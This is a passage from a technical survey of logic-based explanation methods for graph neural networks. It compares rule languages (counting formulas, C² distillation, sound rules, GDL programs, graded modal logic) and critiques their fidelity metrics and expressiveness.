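LogicXGNN takes its subgraphs from the data, which guarantees perfect validity. GLGExplainer also has perfect validity on Mutagenicity, but its data-grounded fidelity is only 39 per cent, so real fragments can still be poor explanations.

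The fidelity comparison is not quite fair. For GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, a concept is present if the graph contains the one subgraph shown for it. For LogicXGNN, a predicate is also present if the labels satisfy its decision tree, which can cover hundreds of different subgraphs. This is a real advantage of LogicXGNN, but the scores don't show how much of it comes from better concepts and how much from richer descriptions. The main text of the LogicXGNN paper also refers to the original definition of a predicate, which includes the network's activations. If the published scores used that definition, they would also be measured over concepts.

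The two BBBP scores also seem to weight the classes differently. GraphTrail scored exactly 50 per cent in all three runs, which is the score for putting every molecule in one class if both classes have equal total weight. With equal weights, LogicXGNN's coverage of 48 and 98 per cent would give a fidelity of 73 per cent, not 85. A score of 85 per cent fits weights proportional to class size, under which always choosing the larger class would score about 75 per cent.

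High fidelity can also mean that there was little to explain. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN matched the predictions of two other types of network on every test graph, but those networks were only 47.5 per cent accurate. The networks probably put nearly every graph in the same class.

### Rules with weights

The formulas of these three methods give a class but not the strength of the evidence for it. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, try to reproduce the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each class. Their method, TreeX, clusters the hidden vectors of the nodes in each graph, and then clusters the averages of these groups across all graphs. Each final cluster is a concept, and the reader sees a typical subgraph for it. The rules have the form

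$$(P_a \vee \neg P_b) \wedge (P_c \vee P_d) \wedge \dots$$

TreeX also computes a vector for each rule from the vectors of its concepts. For a new graph, it multiplies the vectors of the active rules by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through the network's original final layers. Removing a rule then shows how much it contributes to each class.

Lu and colleagues built the BA-Neg dataset to test whether NOT is necessary. Graphs in its four classes contain a house, a ring of five nodes, both, or neither. TreeX's match to the network's class probabilities was 92 per cent with NOT, but only 72 per cent without it. One of its rules, $\neg P_2 \wedge \neg P_5 \wedge \neg P_7$, was true of every training graph with neither motif and of almost no others.

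On Mutagenicity, removing NOT raised the average error in the logits from 1.23 to 6.68, but agreement with the probabilities also rose slightly, from 79 to 80 per cent. NOT is essential when the absence of a subgraph defines a class, but these results don't show that the network's predictions depend on it.

A weighted rule also doesn't define a class on its own. For BAMultiShapes, one TreeX rule for class 1 is $p_1 \wedge (p_1 \vee p_3) \wedge (p_{14} \vee p_{16})$, which simplifies to "a house, and a wheel or a grid". Lu and colleagues write that this matches class 1, but the rule is also true of graphs with all three motifs, which are in class 0. Other rules have to outweigh it on those graphs, so a reader can't understand one rule without the rest.

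Lu and colleagues report that TreeX matches the network's predicted class for 89 per cent of BAMultiShapes graphs, compared with 83 per cent for LogicXGNN. But the two figures come from different networks. Lu and colleagues explained a graph isomorphism network that classified every test graph correctly, and they took the LogicXGNN figure from Geng and colleagues, who explained a GCN with an accuracy of about 80 per cent. The TreeX measure also doesn't test the subgraphs that the reader sees, because TreeX uses the network's hidden vectors to decide which concepts a new graph contains. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call this measure equivalent to data-grounded fidelity.

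In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead build the concepts into the network. They choose the unfolding trees most informative about the classes and train a GNN to predict a score for each one. The score is the number of times the tree occurs in the graph, divided by the length of the vector of all tree counts. If a graph has only two different trees, one occurring three times and the other four, their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. A linear layer then predicts the class from these scores alone, and its weights are the explanation.

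This loses little accuracy. On MUTAG, the model reached 93.5 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for an ordinary graph isomorphism network, and on PROTEINS it was about one point worse. But high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones. In a version with richer concept scores, replacing the selected trees with random ones lowered accuracy on MUTAG only from 93.6 to 92.5 per cent. One possible reason is that the network also learns to predict the classes, so its predicted scores may carry class information that the trees don't.

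Niu and colleagues also changed the weights of two concepts by hand on DHFR, a set of molecules tested against an enzyme. They report that changing both weights at once worked better than the two separate changes added together, and conclude that the concepts act in combination. Their numbers show the opposite:

| Concept changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
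| 42 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 7 |

A linear layer is also less expressive than a Boolean formula over the same concepts. If the only concepts are the presence of a house, a wheel and a grid, no set of weights can separate the classes of BAMultiShapes, because each motif raises or lowers the score for class 1 by a fixed amount. Graphs with two motifs are in class 1 and those with one are in class 0, so these amounts must be positive on average. But graphs with all three motifs are also in class 0, so adding the third would have to lower the score.

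### Absence and alternatives, but not counts

Formulas over concepts can express absence and alternatives, which a single ego-graph pattern can't. LogicXGNN's description of one BBBP predicate uses both. It requires one of the following:

- exactly one oxygen in a certain set of positions, and at least one carbon–oxygen bond among certain bonds, or
- no oxygen in those positions, at least two carbon–oxygen bonds among the same bonds, and no carbon–nitrogen bond there.

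However, NOT can make a rule less informative. One of the two ways for a molecule to be in BBBP's class 1 is $\neg p_{38} \wedge \neg p_5 \wedge \neg p_{31}$, so the explanation for these molecules is only that three predicates are false, and it doesn't identify any part of the molecule. Geng and colleagues similarly object that GraphTrail's formulas can assign a molecule to a class just because it doesn't match any subgraph.

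Most of these formulas still don't include how many times a concept occurs in a graph, only whether it is present, so they don't distinguish a molecule with three nitro groups from a molecule with one. Armgaan and colleagues name this as a limitation of both GraphTrail and GLGExplainer. Niu and colleagues use frequencies, but only relative ones, so doubling every tree count leaves all their scores unchanged.

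LogicXGNN also loses information about amounts when it moves from graphs to nodes. The threshold of 0.18 in the small example comes from the average over a graph's nodes, but the method applies it to each node separately. If one node has the value 0.5 and nine have 0, the average of 0.05 is below the threshold, but the first node still counts as active.

AND also causes difficulty, because when these methods join two concepts, each can hold at a different place in the graph. For example, "contains an atom next to a nitrogen AND contains an atom next to an oxygen" is true of a molecule even if the atom next to the nitrogen is far from the atom next to the oxygen. An activation rule holds at a single node, so its description needs an AND that requires both concepts to hold at that node.

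### How far the formulas describe hidden features

Xuanyuan and colleagues applied AND, OR and NOT to single nodes when they described individual components, but they chose the base concepts by hand. The newer methods find their concepts automatically and differ in how closely those concepts follow the hidden layers.

GLGExplainer's concepts tell us least about a network's hidden features, because they come from explanations of the output and from a separate GNN. TreeX clusters the network's hidden vectors, so each concept is a group of nodes with similar vectors, but it doesn't show which components of the vectors make them similar. In the models of Niu and colleagues, the predicted concept scores are a hidden layer, but training forces that layer to follow the chosen trees, so we learn nothing about the features of a network trained without those trees.

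GraphTrail could describe a hidden component exactly on the dataset by using OR to join all the trees where the component is active. This works if nodes with the same tree always have the same vector, because the component is then active at all nodes with a given tree or at none of them. But the list of trees could be very long, because each tree specifies every neighbour up to the chosen depth. For example, "a nitrogen within one bond" would need a separate tree for every possible arrangement of the other atoms.

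LogicXGNN comes closest to a usable description, since its predicates contain thresholded components of the last hidden layer. For each shape of ego-graph, it learns which labels lead to which activations. To describe one component, we could collect these conditions for all the shapes and join them with OR. The description would apply to single nodes and could include absences and exact counts. It would still cover only the shapes in the training data, so a node with an unfamiliar ego-graph would get no description. Geng and colleagues test the conditions only through predictions for whole graphs, so their results don't show how often the conditions correctly identify the nodes where a component is active.

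## What do counting, rules and graph programs add?

Most formulas over subgraphs record whether a subgraph occurs but not how often. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses counts instead. Its method, SymGraph, comes from the team behind LogicXGNN and has a similar structure, but it learns from the data alone, without a neural network.

### Counting the nodes where a condition holds

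SymGraph first describes single nodes. It takes each node's ego-graph of radius 1 or 2 and computes a hash of its shape, ignoring the labels. It then groups the positions in that shape into orbits, which are sets of positions that a symmetry can swap. In a chain of three atoms, the two ends form one orbit and the middle atom forms another. A decision tree sets thresholds on how many atoms or bonds of each kind an orbit contains. A shape together with one set of thresholds is a predicate. One predicate for BBBP is

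$$(\text{Orbit 0: } \#\mathrm{O} = 1) \wedge (\text{Orbit 1: } \#(\mathrm{C{-}C}) \geq 2)$$

Orbit 0 is the central position, and orbit 1 consists of four bonds around it. The predicate is true if the centre is an oxygen and at least two of the four bonds are between two carbons. These bonds must lie one step further out than the oxygen's own bonds, since a bond to the oxygen can't join two carbons.

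The second level counts the nodes where each predicate is true. If $C_j(G)$ is this number for predicate $j$, a rule for a whole graph can be

$$C_{\mathrm{ring}}(G) \geq 2 \;\wedge\; C_{\mathrm{star}}(G) = 0$$

which means that at least two nodes satisfy the ring predicate and none satisfies the star predicate. Each class can have several such rules, joined by OR.

For molecules and proteins, SymGraph learns the predicates by growing a decision tree with up to 16 leaves for every shape. More leaves allow finer distinctions but create more predicates. SymGraph therefore uses a genetic algorithm to try different combinations of tree sizes, favour those that classify well with few predicates, and vary them over five generations. It then learns the rules by fitting a final decision tree to the counts.

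The table gives test accuracies in per cent. GIN is an ordinary graph isomorphism network, and LogiX-GIN is a version with logic built into its layers. In the "presence only" column, the final tree's inputs show which predicates occur but not how often.

| Dataset | GIN | LogiX-GIN | SymGraph, one tree | One tree, presence only | SymGraph, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 95.0 | 100 | 97.5 | Not tested | 96.7 |
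| PROTEINS | 68.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 83.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| NCI1 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 84.7 |
| BBBP | 87.7 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 89.5 |

Geng and colleagues tested counting on four datasets. It helps on all of them, and most on PROTEINS. But the result concerns the true classes, not a network's predictions, and some of the gain may reflect graph size.

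Geng and colleagues report that SymGraph beats LogiX-GIN by about six points. That figure is for the random forest version, which combines many trees and has no single formula to read. On the same four datasets, the single-tree version leads by only about one point on average, and it is less accurate than GIN on Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BBBP.

Even the single tree takes some work to read. On BAMultiShapes, three different predicates stand for a house, and Geng and colleagues had to match predicates to motifs themselves. The learned rules correctly put graphs with a house, a wheel and a grid in class 0, although the formula that the paper gives as the true rule would put them in class 1.

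SymGraph's predicates would also have two weaknesses as descriptions of a trained network. For graph classification, they don't mark which node is the ego-graph's centre. In ethanol without hydrogens (C–C–O), every atom's radius-2 ego-graph is the whole molecule, so all three atoms satisfy the same predicate. The predicates can also distinguish nodes that message passing can't, such as a node in a triangle from a node in a hexagon. This is useful in a classifier, but it means a predicate may describe a distinction that the network can't make.

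### Distilling a network layer by layer

Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, turn a trained GNN into a series of decision trees. The trees use C², which is first-order logic with only two variables and with quantifiers such as "at least $n$". Pluska and colleagues write its formulas about nodes in an equivalent notation. The simplest formulas are the node labels and $\top$, which is true of every node. AND, OR and NOT combine formulas. For counting, $S\varphi > n$ means that $\varphi$ is true of more than $n$ nodes in the set $S$. This set can be the node's neighbours ($A$), the node itself ($I$) or all nodes in the graph ($1$), among others. C² can therefore count over the whole graph, which graded modal logic can't do.

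For example, $A\mathrm{O} > 1$ means "at least two neighbours are oxygens". In nitromethane without hydrogens, this is true only of the nitrogen, which has two oxygen neighbours. We can use this formula inside another one, $A(A\mathrm{O} > 1) > 0$, which means "some neighbour has at least two oxygen neighbours" and is true of the carbon and both oxygens.

Pluska and colleagues also add proportions to the logic. The formula $A\mathrm{O} > 0.5$ is true of a node if more than half its neighbours are oxygens, a condition no ego-graph pattern can express. The extended logic still can't express "more red than blue neighbours" when there are other colours.

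The method learns one layer at a time:

1. It makes a table with a row for every node. The columns count how many of the node's neighbours have each label, and the last column contains the network's vector for the node after layer 1.
2. It trains decision trees, at most two tests deep, to predict this vector from the counts.
3. It groups leaves that predict similar vectors. Each group corresponds to a formula, which becomes a new label for the nodes.
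4. It repeats these steps for each further layer, using the old and new labels.
5. A last tree predicts the network's answer from counts over the whole graph.

Grouping the leaves limits the number of new labels. A tree with four leaves has 16 possible sets of leaves, but the method keeps at most seven.

On AIDS, the result is a single rule that puts a graph in class 0 if it has more than 12 nodes. It classifies over 99 per cent of the graphs correctly. Pluska and colleagues point out that subgraphs can't easily express such a rule. For BAMultiShapes, the distilled rule puts a graph in class 0 if more than 31.2 per cent of its nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours and at least 15 nodes have at most one neighbour. This rule is readable, but it doesn't include houses, wheels or grids.

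The distilled trees match the networks rather weakly. Pluska and colleagues report that two different GNNs agree with each other more closely than a GNN agrees with its own distilled trees, and conclude that the trees work differently from the networks. The weak match matters less for the researchers' purpose, because they want a readable classifier for the data and use the network only as a guide. The trees are often at least as accurate as the networks. However, Pluska and colleagues found it harder to extract meaningful explanations on datasets other than AIDS and BAMultiShapes.

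The layer-by-layer procedure suits hidden features better than most methods that explain whole predictions do, because its intermediate trees already describe nodes with similar hidden vectors. To describe one activation rule, we could replace the vector in the last column with a 1 for nodes that activate the rule and a 0 for the others. The resulting formulas would have a marked centre and could include absences, alternatives and exact counts.

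### Rules that a network guarantees

A distilled rule can fit every graph in a dataset and fail on the next one. A rule is *sound* for a network if this can't happen. Let $T_r(D)$ be the facts that rule $r$ derives from a graph $D$, and $T_M(D)$ the facts that network $M$ predicts. The rule is sound if

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_M(D) \quad \text{for every graph } D$$

The network predicts everything the rule derives, and may predict more. In the knowledge-graph networks that Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained in the usual way, no pattern guaranteed any prediction. Those networks add up messages, whereas *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average them and have only non-negative weights.

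They consider rules that combine labels with AND, OR and "at least $n$ neighbours have this property". They prove that every sound rule of this kind follows from much simpler sound rules. These simpler rules can mention only the node's own labels and which types of edge it has, not any property of its neighbours.

The proof works by adding unlabelled neighbours to a node, which dilutes the average over its neighbourhood. Suppose the rule "a node with three oxygen neighbours gets label X" is sound. If such a node gains $m$ unlabelled neighbours, the rule still applies, so the network must still predict X. But the average of the oxygen label over the neighbours is now $3/(3+m)$, which is 0.03 for 97 extra neighbours and approaches zero as $m$ grows. Because the network's functions are continuous, its output approaches the output for a node with one unlabelled neighbour. An output exactly at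 the threshold counts as a prediction, so the network must predict X for that node too, even though it has no oxygen neighbours.

This makes soundness easy to check. To test a simple rule, Morris and Horrocks build a two-node graph, give the first node the labels and edges the rule requires, and run the network once. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts the rule's conclusion.

The result depends on how the threshold works. Morris and Horrocks note that requiring the output to be strictly above the threshold would change the theory entirely, and INSIDE-GNN defines active components this way. Suppose a component averages the oxygen label over the neighbours, with weight 1 and no constant. Its value is above zero whenever at least one neighbour is an oxygen, however many other neighbours there are. "Has an oxygen neighbour" is then a guaranteed description of this component. A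 GCN component that responds only to oxygen behaves the same way, because degree normalisation can shrink its value but never make it zero.

Morris and Horrocks also prove that every single prediction of these networks has a sound rule, if rules may limit the number of neighbours. The rule describes everything within reach of the network's layers. One of their examples, put into words, is

> If a node has label $A_1$ and exactly two $P_1$-neighbours, one of which has label $A_2$ and exactly one $P_2$-neighbour, then the node gets label $A_3$.

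The limits prevent dilution, but they make the rules long and specific. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, these rules averaged 25 conditions. Simple rules were enough to explain all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions there.

The table shows how restricting the weights to non-negative values affects test accuracy, and how many simple sound rules Morris and Horrocks found in the restricted networks. Both are averages over five runs. For LUBM, FB237v1 and NELLv1, they searched only for short rules.

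| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Simple sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| WN-hier | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 |
| WN-sym | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 |

The restriction lowers accuracy most on WN-hier_nmhier, whose facts come partly from rules with a NOT. On other datasets it often improves accuracy, perhaps because it prevents overfitting.

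The WN-sym row is the most surprising. The dataset's facts come from monotone rules, and the restricted network predicts them perfectly, yet it guarantees almost no monotone rules. Networks that add up messages, also with non-negative weights, had guaranteed all the rules behind this dataset. Networks with high test accuracy can therefore differ widely in which rules they guarantee.

A sound rule can also be wrong about the data, because it describes what the network predicts. One sound rule for LUBM is that everything is a publication, so the network predicts this for every node of every graph. Publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, so the network has to recognise them without any evidence from neighbours. With non-negative weights, further evidence can't reverse the prediction. A test on typical data might not have revealed such a general error.

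### Programs with intervals

These sound rules can't set conditions on numerical attributes, such as an atom's partial charge. Jeon, Park and Oh (2024), in *PL4XGL*, introduced a small programming language that can, the Graph Description Language (GDL). This is one of their programs:

```
node x <[0.0, 0.5]>
node y
edge (x, y)
target node y
```

The first two lines introduce two nodes and require the attribute of $x$ to be between 0.0 and 0.5. The third line requires an edge from $x$ to $y$, and the last makes $y$ the node that the program describes. The program therefore describes every node with an incoming edge from a node whose attribute is between 0.0 and 0.5. Nodes and edges can have several attributes, each with its own interval.

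GDL is close to the language of ego-graph patterns. *GDLNN* (Jeon and Park, 2025) defines it so that different variables must stand for different nodes, and the graph may contain more than the program describes. An ordinary subgraph is a program in which every interval contains a single value. GDL also allows an interval without limits, which works as a wildcard, and a target, which marks the centre.

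GDL has no NOT, so it can't express "no fluorine nearby". But intervals can express an upper limit if the right attribute is available. In Jeon and Park's version of BA-2Motifs, each node's attribute is its number of neighbours, so the interval [0, 7] means "at most seven neighbours".

Intervals are less suitable for elements. Suppose a single number encodes each atom's element, with fluorine as 3, sodium as 4 and chlorine as 5. Any interval that includes both fluorine and chlorine, such as [3, 5], also includes sodium. The sets of elements a program can match would therefore depend on an arbitrary numbering.

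PL4XGL uses these programs to classify nodes and graphs. Each program has a class and a quality score, and PL4XGL assigns the class of the best-scoring program that matches the node or graph. That program is also the explanation, so the explanation is correct by construction. This guarantee applies to PL4XGL's own decisions and doesn't help explain a separate neural network.

One way to find programs starts from a training graph and writes it out as a program with exact values. The search then makes the program more general, by removing a node or an edge or by opening one side of an interval, for as long as the score doesn't fall. The score in GDLNN is

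$$\mathrm{Score}(P) = \frac{s_+}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $s$ is the number of training graphs that match the program and $s_+$ is the number of those in the right class. The constant $\epsilon$ favours programs that match many graphs. With $\epsilon = 1$, a program that matches only its own graph scores 1/2.

This score rewards precision more than WRAcc does. In a set of 200 graphs, half of them in the right class, a program that matches 90 graphs in that class and 30 others scores 90/121, or 0.74. A program that matches only nine graphs, all in the right class, scores 0.90. WRAcc reverses the ranking, giving the first program 0.15 and the second 0.0225. A search by precision can therefore produce many programs that each cover only a small part of a class.

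GDLNN combines the programs instead of choosing one. It records which programs match a graph as a list of ones and zeros and passes this list to an ordinary neural network. Test accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | GIN | PL4XGL | GDLNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 81.0 | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| NCI1 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| BBBP | 82.9 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| BACE | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| PROTEINS | 71.3 | 62.1 | 68.1 |

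GDLNN improves on PL4XGL but loses PL4XGL's guarantee. It needs LIME, a standard method for estimating which inputs matter to a model, to find the programs behind a prediction. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 programs, and an explanation with 1,000 parts is too long to read. Jeon and Park also describe a version that counts how many times each program matches, but they didn't use it because counting takes longer.

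*ProgNet* (Jeon, Park and Jang, 2026) addresses the narrow programs. It notes that a list of the most precise programs can consist mostly of small variations on one motif, much as several INSIDE-GNN rules can share a subgraph. ProgNet therefore selects programs one at a time and counts only graphs in the right class that no earlier program covers. A program that matches 20 graphs, all in the right class, scores 20/20 at first but only 5/20 if earlier programs already cover 15 of them. Each selected program then adds to or subtracts from the score of a class. The programs are readable, but their weights still depend on hidden vectors because a GNN helps determine how relevant each program is to a given graph.

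GDL could also describe an existing network. The positive examples would be the nodes that activate a rule, and the target would mark each one as the centre. This would be most useful when the network receives numerical attributes.

### Logic inside the layers

Another option is to train a network whose layers are readable from the start. LogiX-GIN, by Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025), builds graded modal logic into a graph isomorphism network. This logic has the same layered structure as message passing, since a formula about a node can refer to formulas about its neighbours. Each layer's rules are ANDs joined by OR. Plantevit and Robardet also worked on INSIDE-GNN, which searches for descriptions only after training.

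In the tests by Geng and colleagues, LogiX-GIN classified every BAMultiShapes graph correctly. It was 2.6 to 4 points less accurate than an ordinary GIN on Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BBBP, but more accurate on PROTEINS. Training was slower, taking about two hours on Mutagenicity, compared with 22 minutes for GIN and six for SymGraph.

Reading the rules takes further work. Geng and colleagues used two layers for BBBP because extracting rules from five layers took more than ten hours. They then discarded trivial results by hand and were left with patterns such as a ring of six carbons and the chain N–C–C, which they consider irrelevant to the task. That judgement comes from a rival team, which had to devise its own filtering after getting no reply about the original procedure. The patterns may also accurately describe what the network uses, even if a chemist wouldn't choose them.

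They also object that LogiX-GIN can mistake a tree for a house, because graded modal logic can describe only how degrees are arranged. This is a weakness if the aim is to find the true motif. But every ordinary message-passing network has the same limitation, and a description of such a network should reflect it.

### Rules in plain English

*GnnXemplar* (2025) uses natural language to explain how networks classify the nodes of large graphs, where exact subgraphs rarely recur. It chooses representative nodes, called exemplars, by comparing hidden vectors. A large language model then writes and revises a rule based on each exemplar's surroundings. In a user study with 60 participants, its explanations were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

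Such rules can express almost anything, but their wording may leave unclear when they are true. A rule needs a precise test before anyone can measure how well it fits. For example, "mostly surrounded by papers on databases" could mean that more than half the neighbours are about databases, or that databases are the most common topic among them. If 40 per cent of the neighbours are about databases and 30 per cent about each of two other topics, only the second reading is true.

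### The languages side by side

In the table, "at least" under counts means that a language can require a minimum number of nodes but can't set a maximum.

| Language | Counts | Absence | Alternatives | Numerical attributes | Marked centre | Guarantee | Existing network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-graph patterns (INSIDE-GNN) | At least | No | No | No | No | None | Describes it |
| Counting formulas (SymGraph) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as averages over an orbit | Only for node classification | The rules are the classifier, if it is a single tree | Replaces it |
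| C² with proportions (logical distillation) | Yes, also proportions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None | Learns from it, then replaces it |
| Simple sound rules (Morris and Horrocks) | No | No | With several rules | No | Yes | Holds on every graph | Describes it, if it uses averages and non-negative weights |
| Long sound rules (Morris and Horrocks) | Yes, for neighbours | Only limits on the number of neighbours | With several rules | No | Yes | Holds on every graph | Describes it, under the same conditions |
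| GDL programs (PL4XGL) | At least; a maximum if degree is an attribute | No | Ranges and wildcards | Yes | Yes, for node classification | The program is the reason for the decision | Replaces it |
| GDL programs (GDLNN) | At least; a maximum if degree is an attribute | No | Ranges and wildcards | Yes | No | None | Replaces it |
| Graded modal logic (LogiX-GIN) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the logic itself | Yes | The rules come from the network's own layers | Replaces it |
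| Plain English (GnnXemplar) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Describes it |

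## Why is a richer language hard to define?

A marked centre, AND, OR and NOT are easy to add to ego-graph patterns, but the resulting language can describe every hidden feature exactly on any finite dataset, however complicated the feature is. NOT lets the language express absence and upper limits, which plain patterns can't do because a pattern that matches a graph still matches as the graph grows.

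### A description for everything

Let $E$ be the ego-graph of some node in the data, with its centre marked. Let $F_1, \dots, F_m$ be all the other ego-graphs in the data that contain $E$. Now consider the description

$$D_E = E \wedge \neg F_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg F_m$$

Within the data, $D_E$ is true of exactly the nodes whose ego-graph is $E$:

- If a node's ego-graph is $E$, it contains $E$. It can't contain any $F_i$, because each $F_i$ has more nodes or more edges than $E$.
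- If a node's ego-graph contains $E$ but isn't $E$, it is one of the $F_i$. It contains itself, so $\neg F_i$ is false.
- If a node's ego-graph doesn't contain $E$, the description fails at once.

If we join these descriptions with OR for all the nodes where a rule holds, we get an exact description of the rule, as long as nodes with the same ego-graph activate the same components. For layer $\ell$ of a GCN, radius $\ell+1$ ensures this, because degree normalisation depends on edges just outside radius $\ell$.

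In a dataset of methanol and dimethyl ether with hydrogens omitted, the description of methanol's oxygen is "O*–C and not C–O*–C", where the star marks the centre. This description is short and informative. But Kamal and colleagues collected 3,490 ego-graphs for one Mutagen rule, and its description could need an entry for each distinct ego-graph.

Such a list would fit just as well if we had chosen the activating ego-graphs by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that we understand the feature. The list also gives no useful prediction for an ego-graph outside the data.

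Some networks have exact descriptions on *all* graphs. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) studies networks that sum messages and use truncated ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. If the weights are rational, each layer can produce only finitely many vectors across all graphs. For example, a component that multiplies the number of oxygen neighbours by 1/4 and then truncates the result can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1.

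Benedikt and colleagues turn each possible vector into a formula. The formulas use linear inequalities between counts:

$$\sum_t \lambda_t \cdot \#\{\text{neighbours with property } \varphi_t\} \;\geq\; \delta$$

One such inequality is "at least twice as many oxygen as carbon neighbours". Graded modal logic can't express this, because it compares counts only with fixed numbers.

Every component of such a network therefore has an exact formula in this logic, but the formula can be enormous. To describe a component in the second layer, the construction goes through all the vectors that the first layer might produce. With 20 components and weights that are multiples of 1/100, it allows 101 values per component, or about $10^{40}$ vectors.

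### Short descriptions depend on the vocabulary

An obvious remedy is to prefer short descriptions. INSIDE-GNN already penalises long activation rules, but it has no such penalty for subgraphs. We could add one by dividing the WRAcc of a description by $\alpha n + 1$, where $n$ is the number of chemical terms in it.

In a hypothetical set of 200 carbon atoms, 100 activate a rule. Each activating atom has one halogen neighbour, which is chlorine for 60 of them, fluorine for 20, bromine for 15 and iodine for 5. The other 100 atoms have no halogen neighbours.

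| Description: "next to …" | WRAcc | Score, α = 0.6 | Score, α = 0.4 | Score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cl | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Cl or F | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.143 |
| Cl, F or Br | 0.238 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.148 |
| Cl, F, Br or I | 0.250 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.139 |
| a halogen | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.208 |

If the vocabulary has only element names, the best description contains one, two or three elements, depending on $\alpha$, but never the complete list. Once the vocabulary includes "halogen", the complete description is always the best, although the network and the data have not changed.

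We could penalize each new word, so that "halogen" is worth defining only if several rules use it. That would stop us from inventing a word for every rule. But someone still has to decide which words to include at the start without a penalty, and a chemist and a graph theorist would choose differently.

### Descriptions that agree on all the data

Two descriptions can be equally short, fit every node in the data and still give different results on a new graph. With ten elements and at most four neighbours per atom, there are 10,010 possible unfolding trees of depth 1 (10 choices for the atom times 1,001 for its neighbours). If the data contain 500 of them, a feature could take either value on each of the other 9,510, so $2^{9510}$ different features have the same values on everything in the data.

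More data of the same kind may not help, because whatever excluded the missing cases may exclude them again. But since we have the network, we can build a graph on which two descriptions disagree and run the network on it.

Suppose the only atoms with two oxygen neighbours in a dataset are the nitrogens of nitro groups. Three descriptions of a component then fit equally well:

- a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours,
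- any atom with two oxygen neighbours, and
- any atom with two oxygen neighbours that have no other neighbours.

Our example is a first-layer GCN component with weight 1 on oxygen and a constant of −0.6. We leave out hydrogens, start with a nitro group attached to a carbon, and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the graph | Value before ReLU | Active at the central atom? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | Yes |
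| Remove one oxygen | −0.19 | No |
| Replace the nitrogen with a carbon | 0.11 | Yes |
| Attach a carbon to one oxygen | 0.04 | Yes |
| Attach a carbon to each oxygen | −0.02 | No |

All three descriptions fail. The component doesn't need a nitrogen, which rules out the description that requires one. It stays active when one oxygen gets another neighbour, but not when both do. The component depends on how strongly degree normalisation weakens the two messages, which would have been hard to guess from the data.

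Replacing labels and adding or removing atoms won't distinguish every pair of descriptions. To test whether a component responds to a triangle or only to the degrees around it, we have to rewire the graph without changing any unfolding tree, for instance by using its double cover.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues recommend some of this themselves. They suggest querying the network, as DISCERN later did. They also want evaluation measures that add subgraphs or test for absence, because it is hard to make a harmless molecule toxic just by removing atoms.

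Some of the graphs that separate two descriptions can't exist as molecules. We can ignore those graphs if we only want to predict the component's behaviour on real molecules, but we have to consider them if we want to know what the component computes.

### NOT reverses the pruning

A richer language also makes the search harder. The pruning in gSpan and INSIDE-GNN works because adding to a pattern never increases the number of ego-graphs that contain it. NOT reverses this, since adding to a pattern never reduces the number of ego-graphs that lack it.

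In a hypothetical set of 200 ego-graphs, half are positive. Pattern $A$ occurs in 90 positive and 30 negative ones. Pattern $B$ occurs in 80 of those 90 and all of those 30. The description "$A$ and not $B$" then matches only 10 ego-graphs, all positive, and has a WRAcc of 0.025. INSIDE-GNN's bound $UB_1$ is also 0.025, so the search would drop the description.

But suppose that adding one edge to $B$ gives a pattern $B'$ that still occurs in all 30 negative ego-graphs and in only 5 of the 90 positive ones. The search would have missed "$A$ and not $B'$", which is true of 85 ego-graphs, all positive, and scores 0.2125.

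A different bound is safe. An extension of $B$ can exclude only ego-graphs that $B$ already excludes. If $B$ had occurred in just 10 of the 30 negative ego-graphs, at least 20 would remain whatever we added to $B$, and so

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} \leq \frac{90}{200} - \frac{90+20}{200}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 0.175$$

This helps only while $A$ is fixed. If the search can also extend $A$, the remaining 20 could disappear too, and the bound rises to 0.225 for any $B$.

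Upper limits cause the same trouble, because "at most seven neighbours" means "no star with eight arms". Another difficulty is the number of different ways to combine patterns with AND, OR and NOT, which is 256 for three patterns and more than four billion for five.

The pruning fails even without NOT if the search counts copies of a pattern. Methane contains four copies of C–H but six of H–C–H, one for each pair of hydrogens. A search for patterns with at least five copies would drop C–H and never reach H–C–H. Counting the *nodes* where a marked pattern is true avoids this, because that number can't rise as the pattern grows.

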